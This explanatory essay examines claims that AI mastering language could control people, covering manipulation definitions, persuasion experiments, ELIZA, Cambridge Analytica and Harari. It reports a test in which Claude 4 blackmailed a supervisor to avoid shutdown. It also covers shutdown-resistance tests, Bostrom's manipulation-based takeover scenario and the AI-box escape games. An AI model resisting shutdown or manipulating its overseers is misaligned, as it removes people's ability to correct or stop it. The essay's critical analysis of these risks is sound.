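# Whether AI systems that understand people and master language could control them

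## What is claimed and what the words mean

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that systems able to converse and write as well as people could end up controlling human societies without force, simply by understanding people and talking to them. The best known of these writers are the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Critics answer that skill with words does not by itself give anyone power over a society. The dispute is partly about how much a conversation with a chatbot changes someone's opinion, and for how long, which can be tested. It is also partly about what "manipulation" and "control" mean, and the two sides can easily misunderstand each other if they use these words differently.

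### The argument in three steps

The argument consists of three claims. The knowledge claim is that AI systems know people better than people know the systems. Philosophers would call this an epistemic asymmetry, meaning that one party knows much more about the other than the other knows about it. The persuasion claim is that this knowledge, together with language mastery, lets the systems change people's minds. Language mastery means the ability to hold conversations and write texts at least as well as skilled people do. The control claim is that whoever can change minds in this way controls the society.

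Louis Rosenberg of Unanimous AI states the first two steps about as strongly as anyone does in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026). He imagines AI agents that speak to people through smart glasses. Such an agent could have a record of the wearer's interests, politics and reactions to earlier sales pitches, and could read emotion in the wearer's face and voice. The wearer would know nothing about the agent, whose own face and voice would be a façade. Rosenberg compares the agent to a thermostat: it tries something, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again until it reaches its sponsor's goal. This is a forecast based on what the devices could sense, and it does not show how far a person's opinions can be controlled the way a thermostat controls a room's temperature.

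The knowledge claim can hold while the persuasion claim fails, and even successful persuasion may not give control. Suppose a financial adviser has served the same client for twenty years. She knows what he earns, what he owes and what he has kept from his family, while he knows very little about her. He may still ignore her advice because he is stubborn, or because he remembers that she earns a commission. Even if he trusts her and nearly always ends up agreeing with her, she cannot sign his cheques or stop him from dismissing her, and a sceptical relative may quickly talk him out of something she spent a month persuading him to do.

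### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

The adviser has several ways of getting her client to sell his house. She can show him the figures for his pension and let him check them. This is persuasion, which changes what someone believes or does by giving reasons or appeals that the person can inspect and reject. She can invent the figures, which is deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief. She can tell him only true stories, all of them about people who kept their houses and died poor. This is manipulation, which bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, usually covertly. She can threaten to tell his family what he has hidden from them, which is coercion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes coercion as cutting a person's acceptable choices down to one. The victim's judgment still works under coercion, and the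 threat depends on it.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, instead count manipulation as a kind of persuasion, partly because people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion tend to mix fair and unfair means. Their point holds for experiments such as those in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), where the researchers instructed the AI to get participants to sign a petition without revealing that it meant to persuade them. Researchers classify such work as "persuasion", though the hidden aim brings it close to manipulation in the sense above.

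Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions of manipulation by four characteristics to clarify when an AI system can be said to manipulate people, even if nobody designed it to.

A system has an **incentive** to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For example, a video recommender rewarded for viewing time has an incentive to keep viewers watching. A system may never act on such an incentive because it lacks the data or ability.

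The authors say a system has **intent** if its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. They make no claim about consciousness. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that left it out would also count accidents.

**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. For Carroll and colleagues, it is probably a requirement for manipulation, because a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. This seems too simple, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure among the standard examples of manipulation, and all of these are hard to miss. Philosophers who start from such cases treat manipulation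 as a kind of pressure, while others treat it as trickery or as a way around a person's reason. Still, concealment seems to help a persuader. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that chatbots persuade less when people learn of their persuasive intent.

**Harm.** On one account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Applying this to beliefs means deciding which changes of mind are bad for people, and in politics there is no neutral way to decide that. Some manipulation may do good. For example, when a government makes organ donation the default on a form, registrations rise sharply, largely because people do not bother to opt out.

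### Control

This dispute draws mainly on two ideas about power from political theory. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would have done so anyway.

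Dahl also gave the idea a measure. Let *x* be B's response and *w* the thing A does to bring it about. Then the amount of A's power is

*M* = P(*x* if A does *w*) − P(*x* if A does not do *w*).

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor politely asks him to, the chance stays at 1 in 100, so asking gives the professor no power over him. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, and *M* is 0.98. The professor's power comes from the right to fail students, not from eloquence.

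Dahl had only relations among people in mind, but his formula can also be applied to machines. A chatbot that raises the chance of someone signing a petition from 10 to 13 per cent has some power over whether that person signs, with *M* at 0.03. Because such a small effect counts as power, showing that an AI has power in Dahl's sense is weak support for the claim that it could control people. Dahl saw no valid way to combine the change in probability, the number of people affected and the range of things they can be made to do into one scale. A large effect on one question in one conversation therefore doesn't show how much else the persuader could get people to do.

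The sociologist Max Weber defined power more strictly, as the chance of realising one's will even against the resistance of others (quoted on the website Who Rules America?). The adviser does not have power in this sense.

But a clever enough adviser might never meet resistance. Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, argued that power can work by shaping what people want, so that no conflict arises. People may then willingly support leaders and policies that damage their own interests. Fears of AI persuasion depend on this idea of power, because a system that shaped people's wishes would not need police to control them. This kind of power is hard to test for, because a population that wants what its rulers want may be under their control or may simply agree with them, and an observer sees the same calm in both cases. That calm may also be misleading, since the political scientist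 James Scott argued that subordinate groups often act out consent in public and dissent in private.

Social control here means the lasting ability to determine what a population does, even when it would resist. This definition includes Dahl's question about what people would otherwise have done and Weber's about resistance. Lukes describes one way to gain this ability.

### What a language model is

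The systems at issue are mostly language models, which are AI systems that developers train on text to produce and respond to language. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts how a text continues, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. This stage uses hundreds of billions of words or more. People wrote most of the text, including pleas, sales pitches, confessions and quarrels, so a model that predicts it well has to learn patterns in how people think and what moves them. Some researchers see evidence that models also represent the beliefs and aims of whoever wrote a passage, but others dispute this, as Carroll and colleagues note. In a later stage, human raters judge the model's answers, and training favours the kind they approve of. Training gives the model information about people in general. Its information about a particular user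 comes from what that user types and any stored notes or profile the company supplies.

Either stage can produce manipulative output without anyone planning it. Novels contain many manipulators that a model can imitate, and raters may approve of an answer because it sounds authoritative, even when it is wrong.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers usually test whether a chatbot changes minds with a randomized experiment, like a medical trial, because asking users whether it convinced them is not enough. Each participant rates their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some participants to a conversation with a persuader and the rest to a control group that gets no persuasion. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin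 and colleagues, 2025), like most of this work, defines the persuasive effect as the average final rating in the persuaded group minus the average in the control group. Analysts use the first rating to adjust for where each person started.

Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, in everything except the conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the three groups began with average ratings of 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3, a spread well within what chance would produce.

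The control group usually talks to a chatbot too, about something harmless. Half of the twelve topics in *DeliberationBench* (2026) were about relations between chatbots and humans, and a pleasant chat about anything might make people view chatbots more favorably. The control participants therefore discussed travel with a chatbot, and subtracting their results removes any effect that chat had on their opinions.

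The result is a percentage-point effect. If the persuaded group ends at 58 on average and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points. Everyone may have moved by 8 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 80 while the rest did not move, so the result does not mean that the persuader converted 8 per cent of the participants.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of scale. Human and AI persuaders did the same task on ten British policy questions, in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Ordinary members of the public, working for an hourly wage and the chance of a bonus, moved their partners by 4.7 points compared with the control group. Individual opinions vary far more than that (the standard deviation of the starting ratings in the transparency experiment was about 25 points), which is one reason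 researchers recruit so many people. The 2025 experiments had 76,977 participants.

Shifting people's attitudes on the 0 to 100 scale also does not show that an AI system can get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured both attitudes and behaviour, and found that the effects on the two were uncorrelated.

### Why the question belongs to AI safety

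AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and many of their plans assume that people can correct a system or switch it off if it misbehaves. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections even though it would by default have an incentive to resist them. The incentive arises because a system with almost any goal will achieve less of it if somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal. Their definition also rules out attempts to manipulate or deceive the programmers, since a working off switch is useless if the system can talk its operators out of pressing it.

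People hesitate to turn off some robots. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how a robot's shutdown affects people, describes an earlier experiment in which participants tended to leave a robot on after it protested emotionally. In another experiment, participants were slower to turn off a robot that seemed intelligent and agreeable.

An AI system could also use words to coerce people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts a test in which Anthropic's model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Like the adviser's threat to tell the family, this required knowledge of a secret but no power to change anyone's mind. It is debatable how much such tests reveal about a model's behaviour elsewhere.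 In a different set of shutdown tests, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once researchers at Google DeepMind explained exactly how to comply, which suggests that unclear instructions had caused at least some of the resistance.

Training may also teach models to persuade. Jones and Bergen point out that when human evaluators decide a model's reward, output that persuades them earns reward whether or not it is right. The same skill could later work on the people who audit the finished model and decide whether to release it. These people are few and talk to the system as part of their job, so it could do damage without reaching a whole population.

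## Persuasive machines and data profiles before language models, 1948 to 2020

People worried that machines could rule without force long before any machine could hold a good conversation. Between 1948 and 2020, they gave two main reasons. Some argued that a machine that thinks better than people will work out what to say or do to get what it wants from them. Others argued that whoever holds enough records about people can predict what they will do, and can therefore steer them.

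### The governing machine

On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* published an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar who wrote about science for the paper. The article discussed *Cybernetics*, a new book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener on control and communication in animals and machines. Computers at the time did calculations for physicists and gunners. One device aimed anti-aircraft fire by predicting where a pilot who knew he was under fire would probably be a moment later. Dubarle thought that if a machine could predict a frightened pilot's movements, one might also be able to predict a market or changes in public opinion.

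Dubarle's *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, would collect figures on production and trade, combine them with the average psychology of the population, and compute what was most likely to happen next. The rest of Dubarle's idea came from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. The machine would make the State the best-informed player in every game and the only one able to coordinate them all. Everybody else would then have to choose between ruin and cooperation with the plan. The machine would never talk to the people it governed, and the State would need neither violence nor eloquence, because even people who hated the plan would have no better move.

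Dubarle also saw that people's reactions might make it fruitless to manipulate them mechanically. In the French text, which the activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), he compares society to a game whose rules keep changing, partly because the players react to each result. His example was the previous month's American presidential election, which Harry Truman won after the Gallup poll forecast his defeat. (Pollsters had stopped interviewing too early, so the forecast may have failed for a simpler reason than Dubarle supposed.) He could think of only two conditions that would make prediction stable. Most people might be so unaware of what was going on that skilled players could exploit them, and perhaps arrange to keep them unaware. Or most people might be willing to leave the decisions to a few leaders. A faster machine would not by itself produce either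 condition.

Wiener translated much of the article in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) but disagreed with it about where the danger lay. He thought the machine was far too crude to rule by itself, and feared instead that a person or group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He also feared that leaders might govern without the machine, using techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had thought of them. He believed that military planners on both sides of the Cold War were already doing something like this with game theory. He doubted that the mathematics would work well on societies, because conditions change before anyone has gathered enough statistics. Figures for the steel industry before the Bessemer process, for instance, are of little use for understanding the industry afterwards.

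The philosopher Mathieu Triclot lists "governing machines are an illusion" among the principles that Wiener might have endorsed (*Has the cyber-world become a reality?*). Wiener himself was more guarded, writing that the machine's weakness had saved people "so far" and that it could not "yet" take in the range of human possibilities. A few pages later he warned that a machine able to learn would not necessarily make decisions that people could accept. His reassurance about machines acting alone therefore depended on the limits of 1950s hardware, while his worry about the people who use them applied regardless of those limits.

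### ELIZA and what its users read into it

The first well-known program to hold a conversation was ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. It searched each typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranking one, cut the sentence into pieces around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. It answered "You are very helpful" with "What makes you think I am very helpful", swapping "you" for "I". If it found no keyword, it typed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark it had stored.

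Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who encourages patients largely by repeating their own words to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can appear to know nothing about a subject without seeming odd. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, and DOCTOR's users likewise supplied most of the meaning in the conversation themselves.

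The famous story about Weizenbaum's program ELIZA concerns his secretary. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, sets out his two accounts of it. In 1967 he wrote that she had watched him build the program, asked to try it, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. In 1976 he concluded that short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Her request for privacy is weak evidence for this, because someone writing in a diary may also ask an onlooker to leave without believing that the diary understands.

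Nobody has found out who the secretary was, and only one side of that conversation survives, according to The Conversation's *My search for the mysterious missing secretary who shaped chatbot history*. The project found that Weizenbaum had tidied up the published sample dialogue, which later writers often attribute to her, and had probably assembled it from several conversations. In print, the unhappy young woman hopes to get along with her mother, but in a version from March 1965 it is her father.

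Better evidence might exist if Weizenbaum had run the experiments he proposed. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum never meant to build a chatbot and wanted a platform for studying how people interpret machines. In a 1962 article, Weizenbaum had already proposed a sardonic measure of success for an "artificially intelligent" program: the percentage of observers it fools, multiplied by the time they take to catch on. In his 1966 paper on ELIZA, he suggested making the program gradually worse to see when people stopped finding it credible, or telling people that they were typing to a machine and asking what they came to believe about it. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study conversation, but they had other questions in mind. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how people made sense of such programs but never published his work.

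Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that ELIZA was a more sophisticated platform than its reputation suggests. But it held almost no information about its users, since it discarded nearly everything they typed. If users did become attached to it, then attachment does not require the epistemic asymmetry described in the knowledge claim. The story is weaker support for the persuasion claim, because ELIZA was not designed to promote a view and nobody reported that it changed anyone's mind. At most, it led people to confide in it. Weizenbaum hoped for a later version that would model the user's beliefs and detect contradictions in them, and he expected conversations with it to often become arguments.

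Companies soon used chatbots to sell things. From 2007 to 2014, Liesl Yearsley ran Cognea, whose platform developers used to build tens of thousands of conversational agents. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, she recalls that people told these agents about their love lives and even gave them passwords. "Every behavioral change we at Cognea wanted, we got," she writes, adding that the company could double a client's sales. She gives no figures that a reader could check, and as a former chief executive she has reason to remember her product as powerful. Her remark about passwords is more interesting, because a company that stores what users confide, which ELIZA did not do, can learn a good deal about them.

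### The AI-box games

Around 2000, people who worried about machines much cleverer than humans often discussed keeping such an AI on sealed hardware, in a "box", as a precaution. It would communicate only by text with a few people, who would release it once they were sure it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the machine would persuade its keepers to let it out. When people told him that no words could make them release the AI, he offered to play its part himself.

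The players met in a private chat channel for at least two hours, one as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid a small sum. After two games he wrote down fuller rules, and he said that he had kept to the AI's side of them all along:

- The AI player may promise anything within the story, such as a cure for cancer, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or anything else of value outside the game.
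- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but may refuse for any reason or for none.
- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper freely decides to release it. Tricking someone into typing the words does not count.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Nathan Russell played gatekeeper in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did so in July 2002 with $20. Both let out the AI, played by Yudkowsky. Other people later offered thousands of dollars for a game, and Yudkowsky played three of these games, winning the first and losing the next two before giving up. The gatekeeper in the first of the three later reported having intended to ignore the money, out of curiosity about the method, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to refuse. Yudkowsky's record of three wins in five games is consistent with that doubt,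 but five games are too few to establish much.

Yudkowsky said he kept the transcripts secret because anyone who read one could say "I wouldn't have fallen for that", whereas people who don't know what happened cannot be so sure. Secrecy is a sensible way to shake someone's confidence, but it makes the games poor evidence. Without transcripts, nobody can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument that would work on a real guard or to something that works only in a game, such as the thought that a win for the AI would make others take the danger seriously. One gatekeeper who released the AI still recommended boxes for real systems afterwards, so the game had not changed that person's mind about using them. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

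A persuader that rarely succeeds could still be dangerous if it gets many attempts. If each conversation carried an independent 1 per cent chance of release, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But the people who run the box decide how many conversations to allow and how many people must agree to a release. The rules of the games gave the gatekeeper sole power to open the box and forbade consulting friends or a committee. (Yudkowsky listed a committee as a possible variant and said that he had no time to try it.) The games therefore test whether a persuader can convince one person when that person's consent is enough for release.

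### Bostrom's superpowers and Cegłowski's cats

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these superpowers, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wants. A system has this superpower only if it is far better at manipulation than those around it.

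In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI system relies on persuasion for only part of the takeover. It hides its aims, uses people's help to gather resources, and finally acts by physical means that nobody can stop. It needs to convince only a few people for a while, which is a much smaller task than keeping a whole population obedient by talking to it.

Bostrom also expects that a system with one superpower could use it to develop others. For example, a system that was good at AI research could use that skill to give itself social skills. This may be harder than it sounds. A chess program can play itself millions of times overnight and get a clear result from each game. A program learning what influences people has to test its attempts either on people, who respond slowly and inconsistently, or on a simulation of people that may be wrong.

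Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, attacked the idea that a superintelligent AI could control people through persuasion in an October 2016 talk, also called *Superintelligence*, which he published on his website Idle Words. He asked his audience to imagine Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour and think up ways to persuade it, but his intelligence won't help if the cat does not want to go in. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who could not pick the cat up, because an AI on a server has no body and would also have to rely on persuasion. In a second example, he said that Albert Einstein, who could use his arms, would have to resort to force, and that his skill in physics would be of little help against a determined cat.

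The joke is a fair objection to the view that a large enough gap in intelligence guarantees control. But cats do not understand language. Hawking couldn't promise the cat a better life at the other end of the journey, lie to it about where the carrier was going, or tell it about another cat that stayed behind and regretted it. He could do all of this with a person, and he could also ask a person to put the cat in the carrier. The example shows that intelligence is not enough without language, but it is little evidence of what intelligence can do when both sides have language.

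Language also helps people under pressure, because they can compare notes, read reviews, ask relatives and tell others how somebody cheated them. A cat that has been to the vet can't warn other cats about the carrier. Anyone trying to persuade many people therefore has to account for what those people tell each other. But control doesn't always depend on persuasion. People decide where most pet cats live, what they eat and whether they have kittens, almost entirely without persuading them.

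Bostrom's argument and the reply to it need not be about a mind that surpasses people in everything. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI could threaten humanity's survival without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. If they are right, a system's particular abilities matter more than its overall intelligence.

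### What Facebook Likes reveal

The other line of thought concerns what a machine could do with records. By 1980 the information that Dubarle's machine would have needed was accumulating. That October *Le Monde* printed an article by Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's elite school for civil servants. Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted it beside Dubarle's. Kalfon wrote that France already had 120,000 computerised files and that the average French person was in two hundred of them. He feared that officials would link the files and deduce things that people had never told anyone. But he also wrote that governing machines are not in themselves influencing machines. Even a complete file on someone may give its holder no way to change what that person does.

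Thirty-five years later Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell (2015) measured how much such a file could reveal, in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. They used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-question personality questionnaire through a Facebook app. It scored five broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers built a statistical model from the pages the volunteers had "Liked", such as those for bands or shampoo brands. The model weighted each Like by how closely it was associated with a trait, and the researchers tested it on people whose answers it had not used. Friends of many of the volunteers also described them on a ten-question form.

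The researchers measured how closely each judgment matched the volunteer's own answers using a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they line up perfectly. The computer's judgments scored 0.56 and the friends' 0.49. The computer needed about 10 Likes to judge better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a husband or wife. The average user had 227 Likes.

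Newspapers made much of the comparison with spouses, but the difference between 0.56 and 0.49 is modest. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, two correlated measures will put a random pair of people in the same order with probability

*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the correlation. Suppose somebody has to say which of two strangers scored higher on extraversion. With a correlation of 0.56 the computer would be right about 69 times in 100, and with 0.49 a friend would be right about 66 times. Tossing a coin would give 50.

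The human judges also had a shorter form, and nobody had trained them on thousands of other people's answers to it. The main comparison measured accuracy against what volunteers wrote about themselves, so it could not show that the computer knew them better than they knew themselves. A further comparison came closer to showing this, because the computer's personality scores predicted a few outcomes, including drug and alcohol use, better than the volunteers' own scores did. A company could obtain such knowledge without asking anyone a question. But a wife knows much that no personality test asks about, for example that her husband hasn't spoken to his brother since a family funeral. If she wanted to talk him into something, knowing this might be more useful than knowing his score for agreeableness.

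### From predicting to steering

Dahl's measure of power, *M*, counts only the difference that an action makes, which such a prediction leaves out. Suppose a model correctly gives a woman a 95 per cent chance of voting for the Labour Party. A rival party that buys this prediction knows something valuable about her, but if its best advertisement leaves her chance at 95 per cent, *M* is zero and the party has no power over her vote. An accurate prediction may even suggest that a person will be hard to steer, since the most predictable people often have the firmest habits.

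To learn what would influence her, the party needs data on how people like her behaved with and without the advertisement. It can get this only by experimenting or making strong assumptions. A personality profile can suggest what to try but cannot show whether it worked.

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether matching advertisements to people's personalities changes their behaviour. The researchers ran three campaigns of real advertisements on Facebook, which reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let them target personality types directly, so they targeted people who had Liked pages associated with a type. In the first campaign, for an online beauty shop, they showed women either an advertisement written for extraverts, with a woman dancing in a crowd, or a quiet one written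 for introverts. Each version went to both types of audience. Across the campaigns, matched advertisements drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

The percentages sound large because the baseline purchase rate was so low. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, roughly one for every 8,000 women. If a mismatched advertisement sells to 1 viewer in 10,000 and a matched one sells to 1.5 in 10,000, then *M* is 0.00005. A shop may be delighted with that increase, but it does not come close to determining what any particular woman buys.

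Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out a more basic weakness in the design in a published reply in 2018. Facebook's software tries to show an advertisement to the people in the target group who are most likely to respond to it, not to a random selection. The women who saw the dancing version may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one, even within the same target group, and some of the extra sales may reflect those differences rather than how well the advertisement fitted the women. Matz and her colleagues answered that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but random assignment would have settled the question, and the campaigns did not use it.

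By then a scandal had made the method famous. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app that also collected data about their friends. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook later estimated that the app might have obtained data on up to 87 million people. Kogan's company turned the data into personality scores for Cambridge Analytica, a British-run political consultancy that worked for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. When newspapers reported this in March 2018, many readers concluded that the firm had won the 2016 election for Trump by using what it knew about voters' personalities, a belief the firm had encouraged in its sales pitches.

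Investigators found extensive wrongdoing but little evidence that Cambridge Analytica had unusual insight into people. The US Federal Trade Commission concluded in 2019 that the firm had deceived the people whose data it took, and Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty over its handling of users' privacy. The British Information Commissioner's Office reported in October 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and that some of its own staff doubted the accuracy of its predictions. The office found no significant involvement by the firm in the Brexit referendum. Kogan told the US Senate that his scores were six times as likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong as to get all five right. He had good reason to play down what he had sold, but his statement is consistent with the staff's doubts.

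The firm held data on tens of millions of people and boasted to clients about controlling behaviour, but it left no evidence that it could do so. No investigation measured how many votes the advertisements changed, so the affair can't show that psychological targeting fails.

### Hacking humans and epistemic inequality

The boldest version of the argument from data came from Harari. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020 he presented it as a formula:

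*B* × *C* × *D* = *AHH*.

Yuval Noah Harari claimed that biological knowledge multiplied by computing power and data equals the ability to hack humans. He used "hack" to mean knowing people better than they know themselves, and so being able to predict their choices, manipulate their feelings and make decisions for them. He argued that a government or company would not need perfect knowledge, because people know themselves rather badly.

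The formula has no units and is best read as a slogan. Multiplying the three factors means that the ability disappears if any of them is missing. All three help to predict what people will do, but none represents a means of acting on people or how strongly they respond. A doctor with a complete record of a patient's lungs may be able to predict that the patient will go on smoking, and may still have failed for twenty years to make him stop.

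Harari's own example includes the missing factor, the power to punish, though he did not name it. He asked the audience to imagine North Korea in twenty years, with everyone wearing a bracelet that monitors blood pressure and brain activity. Someone who claps for the leader while feeling angry would be in a labour camp the next morning. Such a bracelet would be dreadful, since it would end the private dissent that James Scott described, but it would not change anyone's opinion of the leader. The control comes from the camp, and the police use the data to decide whom to send there. When Harari returned to the subject in 2023, he focused on language instead of biometric monitoring.

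Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist who taught at Harvard Business School, paid more attention to the means of acting on people. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes companies that collect records of what people do, sell predictions based on them, and then discover that the surest way to make a prediction come true is to nudge people towards it. One of her examples is *Pokémon Go*, a 2016 phone game in which players walk around real streets looking for imaginary creatures. Businesses, including McDonald's in Japan, paid to have the game give players a reason to visit them. The company could steer players with very little psychology, because it controlled where the rewards were and players who wanted them went there.

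Companies know a great deal about their users, who can find out little about what the companies know or how they use it. Zuboff calls this gap epistemic inequality. It resembles the asymmetry in the knowledge claim, but in Zuboff's account the owners and employees of companies know more than other people do, and the machines are their equipment. A court can order a company to hand over its files, a legislature can forbid it to collect them, and an employee can take copies to a newspaper, as happened with Cambridge Analytica. These remedies would not help much against a system whose makers did not understand it themselves.

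## The claim that mastering language gives power over society, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people had used it to get well-written answers on almost any subject. In 2020 Harari had worried about governments and companies with biological data, but now he worried about AI's command of language. He argued that an AI system could change the laws people live under and the money they use, even if it had no data about them individually.

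### Harari's argument from stories

Harari made the argument in March 2023 in a *New York Times* essay with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign against manipulative technology. They called language the operating system of human culture, in a passage that Berkowitz (2023), in *AI Devouring Human Culture*, quotes at length. A month later Harari, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, set out the reasoning more fully for *The Economist*. It has four steps:

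1. Money, laws, human rights and gods exist because people tell stories about them and believe those stories.
2. The stories consist of language, in which Harari includes images and sounds.
3. AI has mastered language.
4. AI can therefore write new stories, and so remake the institutions that rest on the old ones.

Money is Harari's best example. More than nine-tenths of it is only data on computers, and he thinks its value comes from what bankers, finance ministers and cryptocurrency promoters tell people about it. He told Edwards (2024), in an interview for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that everything collapses when people stop believing the story. Bank runs suggest that he is partly right. But people also accept pounds because they need them to pay their taxes, which the tax office can enforce whether or not they believe the story.

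His examples of gifted financial storytellers are Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff, who talked investors into handing over billions of dollars. Madoff kept his fraud going for decades, until frightened clients asked for more cash than he had in December 2008. The frauds show how much harm words can do to people who trust the speaker, but they are odd examples for the view that storytelling gives lasting power, because all three went to prison.

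Harari suggests several ways in which a machine's stories could reach people. Machines could write scriptures for new cults, as anonymous posts did for the QAnon conspiracy movement. They could argue about politics online, which he considers an unfair contest: nobody gains anything by trying to change a bot's declared opinion, while the bot can keep refining its messages until one works. (A person can, of course, stop replying.)

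Harari also argues that AI systems could befriend people. His example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and lost his job over it. Harari thinks Lemoine was probably wrong, but asks what else a chatbot could get people to do if it could get someone to risk a lucrative career. Google said at the time that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had drawn such conclusions. Persuading one person among hundreds would do little to sway a population, though it might be enough for a system that needed one insider. Lemoine was of little use even as an insider, since Google dismissed him and kept control of the program.

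Finally, Harari suggests that people may come to treat a single AI adviser as an oracle, and stop reading newspapers or comparing products because asking is easier. People would keep going back to it because its answers are usually right, so it wouldn't have to stir their emotions or even be friendly.

Harari fears that if machines came to produce most stories, laws and religions, people could end up behind a curtain of illusions without noticing. This would be the kind of power that Lukes described, and it would be just as hard to test for.

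The economist Pierre Lemieux replied within days, in Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the danger depended on whether people would become "intellectually streetwise" before machines became good enough to swindle them, and he was not confident that they would. But he disliked Harari's remedy, an agency that would approve AI tools before their release as drug regulators approve medicines, because he expected a state that controlled AI to use it against disobedient citizens. One of his readers disputed the premise that more text means more influence, arguing that people already produce far more political writing than anyone reads, so a hundred million chatbots would still have to find an audience.

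### What *Nexus* changes

*Nexus* (2024), Harari's history of information networks, still treats stories as a source of power but gives organisations a larger role. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, he says that America's best corporate tax lawyer would be weaker than any lion on the savannah, but is stronger than all the world's lions within the American legal system because she knows how to use it. He thinks AI is now in the lawyer's position, since banks use it to decide on loans and companies use it to decide whom to hire. He therefore worries about "AI bureaucrats, not the Terminators".

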